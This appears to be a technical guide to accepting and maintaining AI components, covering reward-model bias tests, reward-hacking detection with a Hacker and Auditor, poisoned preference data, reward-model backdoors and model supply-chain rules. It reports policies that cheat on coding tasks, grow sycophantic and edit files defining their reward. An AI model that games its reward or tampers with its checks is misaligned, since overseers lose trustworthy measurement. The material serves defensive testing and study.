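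A reward model keeps some of its base model's leanings even after preference training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested for these leanings in ten leading open-weight reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The prompts were 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to each question.

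They then checked where words from a psychological word list came in each ranking. The list separates words about agency, or individual achievement ("success", "skills"), from words about communion, or relationships ("love", "friends"). For the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

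The effect sizes, measured as Cohen's *d*, were 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of their values. If the values follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher group is larger than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a good deal.

The highest-scoring tokens matter most, because training pushes the policy towards them. On average, the top ten for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they favoured agency only in comparison with Gemma-based models.

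Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models themselves, both before and after instruction tuning. To compare two language models across their shared vocabulary, they calculated for each token

*difference = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)*

where *p* is the probability that Gemma gives the token and *q* is the probability that Llama gives it. If Gemma gives "Freedom" 5% and Llama gives it 50%, the difference is 0.63. A token with probabilities of 0.0001% and 0.001% has the same ratio but a difference of only about 0.00001, so tokens that neither model would write hardly count. In all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, "Freedom" came out above "Love", and the gap usually grew with model size.

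The difference also persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma with the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed much the same. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data narrowed the gap further, and roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it.

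Reward models built on Qwen leaned towards communion more strongly than those built on Gemma, and even training on 100,000 preference pairs did not close their gap with the Llama or Gemma models. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team's training method preserves more of the base model.

Either leaning may be unsuitable for the task, though neither is an error. A careers service, for example, might not want a policy that consistently puts ambition before family. The extent of the leanings' effect on full answers is less certain, because Christian and colleagues scored single tokens and did not train policies with the ten reward models. However, earlier searches for high-scoring multi-token answers found similar patterns.

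An organisation can turn the method into a check:

1. Write about 50 short questions on values that matter for the intended use, half positive and half negative.
2. Score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to each question. With 100,000 tokens, this takes five million scores, but each is for a very short text.
3. Read the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens for each question.
4. Repeat the test on a reward model with a different base, and compare the rankings, not the scores, of the words that both vocabularies contain.
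5. Write full answers that express the values on which the two differ, and see whether the difference remains.

### Changing one feature at a time

A paired test shows whether a reward model gives an answer a higher score just because it has a particular feature. The tester takes an answer, makes a second version that differs only in that feature, and scores both with the model.

| Change to the answer | What the score should do |
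|---|---|
| Make the same points at twice the length | Fall or stay the same |
| Begin by praising the user's question | Stay about the same |
| Turn prose into bullet points | Stay about the same, unless the request suits a list |
| Agree with a mistake in the user's message | Fall sharply |
| Replace a correct fact with a false one | Fall sharply |

A language model can write the second version in each pair, but a person should check a sample, because a rewrite meant to change only the length may also drop a fact. About 300 pairs are enough to show a clear preference.

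The size of the change in score matters as well as its direction. If padding an answer adds 0.5 points on average and correcting a false statement adds 0.4, a policy gains more from padding than from accuracy. The tester should also try extreme versions, such as answers eight times the usual length, because training can lead a policy to produce answers far more extreme than any in the preference data.

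### When an unbiased reward model amplifies a bias

A reward model can pass a paired test and still make a policy more biased. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a Qwen model to respond in two ways to prompts containing "can you". About half of its answers were good but repeatedly mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor and did not mention it. They then used four outside reward models for best-of-N selection among this policy's answers.

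In a paired test with 1,000 prompts, all four reward models usually preferred the answer without "AI" when the two answers were otherwise similar. Among sampled answers, however, all four gave higher average scores to those with "AI".

| Reward model | Paired test: prefers answer with "AI" | Sampling: average score with "AI" | Sampling: average score without "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 24.2% | −6.34 | −37.4 |
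| SARM | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.44 | 1.42 |

The answers that mentioned "AI" scored higher because they were better, so the reward models were right to prefer them. But the more answers the reward models chose from, the more often the chosen one mentioned "AI". Testing one attribute at a time can't reveal this problem, because it comes from how the policy combines attributes.

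The effect was stronger when the preference data also came from the policy's own answers. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for quality, and a reward model trained on its rankings preferred "AI" in 76.9% of paired tests. RLHF with that reward model raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. People ranked the answers much as GPT-4.1 did, so better labelling would not have prevented the problem. Nine other biases, including promoting Tesla and claiming that one sex is superior, also became more common under best-of-N sampling.

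Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between bias and quality, and nobody knows how often such links arise in ordinary training. With a weaker link, best-of-16 sampling still raised the share of biased answers from 11.0% to 33.2%. The share did not rise when biased and unbiased answers were equally good. Three reward models designed to resist reward hacking either failed to stop the increase or lost much of the improvement in quality.

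An organisation should therefore add a sampling test with its own policy. The policy writes 16 answers to each of several hundred requests, the reward model chooses one per request, and the tester compares the chosen answers with the full set. A language model can list the differences, which may reveal features nobody thought to test. If a brand name appears in 5% of all answers but 20% of the chosen ones, a paired test can show why. If the reward model also prefers the brand name in pairs, the organisation can look for another reward model. If it does not, the policy's better answers probably mention the brand more often, and the policy needs correcting instead.

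### Searching for bad answers with high scores

The tests so far cover features that a tester chooses or that already appear in a policy's outputs. An adversarial search looks for bad answers that the reward model scores highly, as training would, but does so before the reward model has influenced a real policy.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two models against each other. The Hacker is a language model that learns to write answers that get high scores from the reward model. The Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor detects an exploit, so it has to find new ones, and the Auditor then learns from those.

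The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are actually good. To choose among them, Beigi and colleagues calculate

*suspicion = (1 − C) × G*

*G* is how far the answer's score exceeds that of the answer people preferred. *C* measures whether the answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does in the reward model's activations. An answer is therefore most suspicious when it scores high but differs from the rejected one in an unusual direction.

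The test of the Auditor used 500 good answers and 500 exploits, all of which the reward model had scored highly. The reward model's average scores were 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits, while the Auditor's were 0.89 and 0.21. The reward model's averages are close partly because the test left out low-scoring answers. GPT-4, which read only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34, so a good language model can catch many exploits without access to the reward model's internals.

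The Auditor can also protect a training run. Beigi and colleagues multiply each score by the Auditor's probability raised to a power, usually 2. With a power of 2, a good answer with a probability of 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and an exploit with a probability of 0.21 keeps 4%. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Measure | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | RLHF with the Auditor |
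|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheats on coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Exploits can spread from one task to another. A Hacker trained only to cheat at coding also became more sycophantic, and its rate of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. An organisation that plans to use a reward model only for coding should therefore also check how the policy behaves in conversation.

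The method needs the reward model's files and a lot of extra training. If people preferred the wrong answers in the original data, the Auditor will classify an exploit that resembles those answers as genuine. The experiments covered three well-known kinds of exploit, so they provide little evidence of how well the Auditor would detect an unfamiliar one.

An acquirer can run an acceptance check without the whole system. It can ask a capable language model to write bad answers, show it the reward model's scores, and have it keep revising the highest-scoring ones. People then read the answers that end up with the highest scores. If a few hours of searching produces fluent nonsense that scores above good answers, RLHF may well exploit the same weakness. A longer search might still find a weakness if this one finds nothing.

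### What to measure in a trial run

The trial run before a reward model's full use should record two scores at regular intervals, one from the reward model and one from people or an independent scorer. If the reward model's score keeps rising while the other falls, the policy has started to exploit the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends adversarial prompts and safety tests, since a high reward score is not enough.

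A short trial run can miss problems that develop slowly. In the experiments by Beigi and colleagues, cheating at coding appeared early and abruptly, and true performance fell below its starting level. When the problem was excessive length, true performance peaked early and then declined. When it was sycophancy, the reward and true performance rose together for a long time before they diverged. The trial therefore needs to last long enough for slow problems to appear, and the organisation should keep measuring during the full run.

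The independent scorer should have a different base model and different preference data from the reward model, or it may share the reward model's errors. Beigi and colleagues give shared errors as the reason that comparing several reward models missed many exploits. The scorer can also have its own biases, so people should grade at least a few hundred answers without knowing which version of the policy produced them.

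The tester first runs a test that uses less compute because it needs no training. The policy generates 1,000 answers to each of 100 requests. For each request, the tester takes the answer the reward model scores highest among 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and then all 1,000 answers, and has the independent scorer grade each choice. If the grades fall after 64, the reward model is unreliable under strong optimisation. Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between the reward model's score and the true score in this method, called best-of-N, and in RLHF, though the true score peaked higher with RLHF. The test is therefore a useful warning, but it can't show exactly when to stop training.

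### Poisoned preference data and backdoors

Someone who supplies preference data can plant a bias by making the preferred answers share a feature. To measure how much data this takes, Hahm and colleagues replaced 0%, 3% or 5% of a public preference dataset with pairs in which only the preferred answer mentioned "AI". They trained a reward model on each mixture and used it for best-of-N sampling. The 5% mixture noticeably increased the bias, to about the level produced by the fully biased dataset.

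In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, 5% is 5,000 pairs, far more than the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in pretraining. The comparison is loose because the two experiments planted different behaviour and the reward-model experiment varied only the share of biased pairs. That experiment also used the policy whose better answers already mentioned "AI". With ordinary policies, RLHF using a reward model trained on the fully biased data had a weaker effect, raising the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 10.0% to 21.4% for a Qwen model and from 11.0% to 15.0% for a Llama model.

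Counting words can reveal this kind of poisoning. For each word, the tester compares the number of pairs in which only the preferred answer contains it with the number in which only the rejected answer does. Suppose a brand name normally appears only in the preferred answer in 2% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in another 2%. Poisoning 5% of the data would change these figures to about 6.9% and 1.9%. Some differences will be legitimate, since good answers use some words more than bad ones. A political viewpoint that uses no particular words is harder to count, but a language model can first label the answers that express it.

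A reward model could also have a backdoor that gives high scores to any answer containing a trigger. Scanners that examine a model's written output won't work on a reward model that outputs only a score. The tester can adapt the method of Christian and colleagues by adding each token in the vocabulary to a few bad answers and looking for a jump in score. This could expose a one-token trigger, but it would probably miss a longer phrase or a trigger in the user's request.

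### Why NIST advises separate storage

NIST's AI profile recommends storing reward models separately from other AI models and from data, as part of a high-priority task on access to code. Booth and colleagues give no specific reason, but the practice generally aims to prevent theft and unauthorised changes. Two features of reward models make separation useful.

A reward model helps decide what counts as a good answer, so if one intruder or careless employee can change both the policy and the reward model, a damaged policy may go on getting high scores. The risk may also come from the policy itself if it can use tools. Hahm and colleagues cite research in which language models edited files that defined their reward, although nobody used those files in actual training.

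Secrecy also matters, because anyone with a copy of the reward model can search it for bad answers with high scores, as the Hacker does, and then slip them into the training data. Separate storage does little to prevent this if the reward model is publicly available to download, but it still protects the organisation's copy from changes.

The reward model can be stored separately even on the same machine, in an area with its own permissions where the training system can request scores but can't change the files. Few people should be able to change both the reward model and the policy. Before each training run, the organisation should compare the reward model's hash with the approved one. It should also keep the independent scorer and its test questions where neither the policy nor the training system can reach them.

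## Keeping an accepted component within requirements

A component can stop meeting an organisation's requirements even if none of its files change. A new library version may load it differently, somebody may discover an existing fault, or the organisation may start using it for a different purpose. NIST therefore asks acquirers to verify components throughout their life cycles (Task PW.4.4 in its profile).

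To keep a component within requirements, the organisation has to decide at acceptance what would make the acceptance out of date. Each requirement needs a check with a pass mark, a record of what was checked and how, and a list of events that require repeating the check.

### An acceptance record for a summariser

In this invented example, a firm of building surveyors wants a model to summarise its inspection reports. It picks an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and an adapter that a contractor trained on 2,000 of the firm's old summaries.

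| Requirement | Acceptance check | Record | What triggers a new check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files are the publisher's and the contractor's | Verify signatures and compare hashes | Hashes, signers and exact revisions | A new revision or a move to another server |
| Loading runs no code from the files | Accept only safetensors, look for Python files, load once in a sandbox | Tools, versions, dates and results | A new library version, new scanner rules or a published warning |
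| At most 3% of summaries contain a serious error | A surveyor grades 400 summaries | Test reports, grades, chat template, settings and software versions | Any change to the model, adapter, template or settings, or a new type of report |
| The licences allow commercial use | Read the licence of every model in the lineage | Dated copies | A new revision or a new use |

The record also names the person who accepted the summariser and the person who may switch it off. In March the surveyor finds four serious errors in the 400 summaries, a rate of 1%. The true rate is probably below 2.3%, so the summariser passes.

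Some changes are easy to miss. For example, the firm might gradually take on older buildings, whose reports the model handles badly. To catch this, a surveyor grades 50 random summaries a month, and the firm repeats the full test if three or more have serious errors. If the true error rate is still 1%, this happens by chance in about 1.4% of months. If the rate has risen to 5%, the chance of triggering the full test is 46% in any one month and 84% within three months.

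### The publisher issues an update

In June the publisher releases new weights that are supposed to handle long documents better. The firm has pinned the old revision, so it keeps using the old weights until somebody decides to switch. The firm runs every check in the table on the new files, then grades summaries of the same 400 reports.

The new model with the old adapter made 14 serious errors, or 3.5%, and failed. Both versions got two of the reports wrong, the new one alone got 12 wrong, and the old one alone got two wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The extra errors more likely occurred because the adapter is a correction to weights the new model no longer has.

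The contractor trains a new adapter on the new weights. This combination makes five errors and passes, and the firm puts it into service in July. The firm keeps the complete March version, including its adapter, template, settings and software versions, because the old weights with the new adapter would be a third, untested combination.

### A scanner flags the base model

In October a public security database flags the base model as unsafe. The firm works through four questions:

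1. **Does the warning concern a file the firm uses?** If it concerns a pickle file in the publisher's repository and the firm copied only the safetensors version, the firm notes this in the record and carries on. If it concerns the weights themselves, changing the format doesn't help.
2. **What else contains the file?** The firm searches its storage for the hash, then uses its lineage records to find quantised copies and merged models, which have different hashes.
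3. **Should the summariser stop while somebody investigates?** Most scanner alarms are false, but a pause may be cheap.
4. **Would the March version be any safer?** Rolling back is useless if the old revision has the same fault.

For the third question, the firm can compare two costs:

*pause if probability that the warning is right × damage before the investigation ends > cost of the pause*

A 3% chance of $500,000 in damage is an expected loss of $15,000. If having surveyors write their own summaries for two days would cost $4,000, the firm should pause.

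If the file contained malicious code, deleting it is not enough, because the code may have run every time the model loaded. The firm also has to treat the server as compromised and replace any passwords and keys stored there.

### How widely flagged models are used

Many projects appear to have no such process. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) is the first large study of what happens to models after a scanner flags them. The researchers took 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had listed as unsafe by January 2026. They searched for the models' exact names in public code on GitHub and in Hugging Face Spaces, and used base-model tags to find derivatives.

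| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 | 419 models, 43 of them also flagged |
| Spaces | 657 | 1,239 apps |

"Flagged" here means that a scanner classified a model as unsafe, not that anyone proved it malicious. The flagged model with the most derivatives (100) is a YOLO model, and scanners often flag harmless models from that family. The most referenced model (976 mentions) is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated software tests.

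A mention in code also doesn't prove that a program ever loads the model. But the search missed private code, other hubs and any program that assembles a model's name as it runs. Nguyen and colleagues describe the counts as an approximation of possible exposure.

One sentiment classifier appears in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces and has 24 fine-tuned derivatives, only four of which have switched to safetensors. One of the repositories belongs to activepieces, an office automation tool that its developers also publish as a ready-to-run package. A company that installs such a package may not know that its code refers to the model, so an inventory has to cover models inside acquired software as well as those the company downloaded itself.

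The researchers then looked at how programs use the flagged models. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files, and converted each into a graph of how the model's name moves through the program. An algorithm searched the graphs for the structures that recurred most often. It found 809, which came down to 195 after the removal of those contained in larger ones. They fall into four groups:

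- The program passes the model's name straight to a function that downloads or loads it.
- It stores the name in a variable first.
- It passes the name through a function that the project's own developers wrote.
- It loads the model only under some condition, such as when no saved copy exists.

None of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's hash or provenance. Even the conditions in the last group only determined which model to load or whether to download it. This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon, but the method is designed to detect frequent structures, so it would miss checks that only a few projects make. It would also miss checks at a company that verifies models in a separate step and lets its programs load only from an approved store.

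Nguyen and colleagues examined 289 of the models more closely and found 554 places where a program loaded one. They judged 553 of these open to the fault the scanner had reported. In 272 cases the loading function had no protection against unsafe files, in 261 the programmer had left out or turned off a protective option, and the other 20 involved code that runs while a model is in use. The figure of 261 is probably too high, because the researchers counted a PyTorch call as unprotected if it didn't mention the weights-only option. Current versions of PyTorch turn that option on by default, so some of those programs are safe.

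For ordinary software packages, tools warn developers when a project depends on a version with a known flaw. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. They recommend that the common download functions show a warning or require approval when a program requests a flagged model. Until such tools exist, an organisation has to compare its inventory with the public databases.

### NIST's tasks after acceptance

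Several tasks in NIST's profile concern models already in use. The profile addresses some of them mainly to developers, but an organisation that builds a model into its own software can apply them too.

| Task | Priority | What Booth and colleagues advise |
|---|---|---|
| PS.3.1 | Low | Keep the reasons for choosing the model with the archived release. Models may need to go into the asset inventory |
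| PW.8.2 | High | Retest models after retraining or when new data sources are added |
| RV.1.1 | High | Log and analyse all inputs and outputs. Watch databases of flaws and incidents, including those in machine-learning libraries |
| RV.1.2 | Medium | Scan and test often, mostly automatically, and audit models periodically |
| RV.2.2 | High | Set criteria for when to stop using a model and when to roll back. Consider being ready to stop at any time and continue by other means |

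The inventory appears only in a note under a low-priority task, although most other tasks depend on it. An organisation can't respond to a warning about a model it doesn't know it has, so it would be sensible to start with the inventory.

The profile gives no intervals for "frequently" or "periodic". The surveyors might check the databases every week, since a program can do it, and hold an audit once a year. The audit should include an actual, timed rollback, because a saved model is of little use if the old library versions it needs are no longer available.

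The criteria for stopping are easier to apply if the firm writes them before anything goes wrong. The surveyors could decide to stop the summariser at once if an investigation confirms malicious code in any file it loads, and to roll back if the current version fails a test that the previous one still passes. The previous version also has to pass today's security checks, because people may have found flaws in it since the firm stopped using it. Booth and colleagues add that plans should allow for the time and expense of rebuilding a model, which for the surveyors would mean paying for another adapter.

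### When a supplier withdraws a model

A customer of a hosted model usually can't roll back to an earlier version, because the provider decides which versions stay available. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers after complaints. Developers who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface kept their access that time. The notice a customer gets can therefore depend on which of the provider's services they use.

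Most importantly, the notice period for withdrawing a model should be longer than the time needed to approve a replacement. If testing a new model takes six weeks and the contract requires only 30 days' notice, the customer is left without an approved model for 12 days. It can negotiate a longer period or keep a second model tested and ready. Since a provider can also change a model without withdrawing it, the customer should run a fixed set of test requests every week and investigate if the results shift.

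Open-weight models can also become unavailable, though only for new downloads. In early October 2026 the model hub Hugging Face removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose maker advertised it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that similar models from the same account and others were still there in November, and the company didn't explain the difference. Few organisations would miss that model, but the case shows that a hub's removals can be hard to predict. A program that downloads its model each time it starts will fail if the hub removes the model, but loading an approved copy from the organisation's own storage avoids this.

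### Dependence on one hub

On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, says the hub has more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and that over 200,000 companies use it. He promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it.

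Nvidia has not yet completed its purchase of Hugging Face. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that this was still the plan. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Such an inquiry may end without action.

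An organisation has reason to limit its dependence on Hugging Face whoever owns it, so it doesn't need to predict the outcome. Hugging Face's hub stores and scans the models and keeps the revision history that pinning relies on, and the company also develops the Transformers library. Keeping local copies of the approved files, their signatures and the matching library versions protects the models already in use. For new models, the organisation can check whether the publisher also releases them on its own site or another hub. It can also block the connection to Hugging Face for a day to see what stops working.

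### Who carries the legal duties after a modification

An organisation that modifies a model may take on some of the duties of its developer. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold for modifiers: a company becomes the provider of the modified model if

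*computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original*

A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is 6 × weights × tokens. If the surveyors' base model learned from 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, and the threshold, a third of that, is 2.4 × 10^23. Training the adapter on 2,000 examples of 4,000 tokens each, three times over, took at most 1.2 × 10^18 operations. The firm would have to do about 200,000 times as much training to exceed the threshold.

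If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for models in the Act's "systemic risk" class. The adapter is far below both, but continued pretraining can come much closer. Code Llama's 500 billion extra tokens were a quarter of the 2 trillion used for Llama 2, so a modification on that scale would stay below the one-third threshold, while 700 billion tokens would exceed it.

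A modifier above the threshold has to document only its own changes and added training data, and the original provider remains responsible for the original model. If the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the modifier also takes on the extra duties for that class. A modifier below the threshold still has to follow the licence, data protection law and the Act's separate rules for AI systems.

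Those separate rules can apply without any training. A company that changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes "high-risk" takes on the duties of that system's provider. The surveyors could take on these duties by using their summariser to rank job applicants, even with its weights unchanged. A new use should prompt a legal check as well as a technical one.

The Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models from August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply from the same month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Anyone relying on those dates or on the one-third threshold should check the current texts, since the guidelines allow for revision.

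### NIST's overlays, US defence guidance and medical-device rules

NIST's planned control overlays would turn some of this advice into specific security controls. In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) proposed a general volume and one each on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. It intended to publish drafts of the first two by the end of June but had not listed either as of October. The whole series is due in 2027 if resources allow.

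The outline warns that a minor configuration change can significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, so the analysis before any change should cover libraries and data as well as the model. It calls for vulnerability scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. It assumes the organisation already has NIST's "moderate" set of ordinary security controls, which a small firm may not have. NIST lets organisations adopt as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as they like.

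The US Department of Defense has more settled guidance (DoD, 2025). Under version 2 of its AI cybersecurity guide, published in July 2025, a model doesn't need its own authorisation to operate, but the computer system that runs it does. That system's authorisation file includes the model's source, training background, scan results and test results. Adding a model to an approved system doesn't usually require a new authorisation unless it changes the level of risk, and a named official makes the decision.

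Before putting a model into use, teams following the guide should also define the conditions for retraining it. They should retest the model after fixing flaws in the underlying system, because a security patch can affect the model, and they must review the security controls at least once a year. When the team retires a system, it has to dispose of the weights, data and test results as well as the hardware. A private firm could copy most of this, although a company of 20 people may not have anyone independent enough to fill the official's role.

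Medical device makers have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. The international standard IEC 62304 uses the term "software of unknown provenance" for ready-made software that was not developed for a medical device, or software whose development records are inadequate. Most downloaded models would fit that description. The manufacturer has to record each item's name, maker and exact version. If a failure could contribute to an injury, the manufacturer also has to specify what the item must do and what hardware and software it needs, and review any list of known faults the supplier publishes.

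| | NIST's overlays | DoD guide | IEC 62304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Anyone who chooses to | DoD bodies and contractors running AI systems for them | Medical device manufacturers |
| Main record | Configuration of the model, libraries and data pipeline | Evidence about the model in the system's authorisation file | Identity and version of each item, with its requirements if failure could injure someone |
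| When to check again | At deployment, after significant changes and at risk-based intervals | When adding a model, after system fixes and at least yearly | When the item or the device's software changes |
| Status | Outline only | In use since July 2025 | Long established |

The medical standard fits models less well on known faults. Makers of ordinary software often publish lists of bugs, but few of the models in Erfan and colleagues' sample came with any mention of technical limitations. A device manufacturer that reuses a model may therefore have to find the faults itself.

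The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes to an AI-enabled device, including the tests each change must pass. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without submitting a new application for each one.
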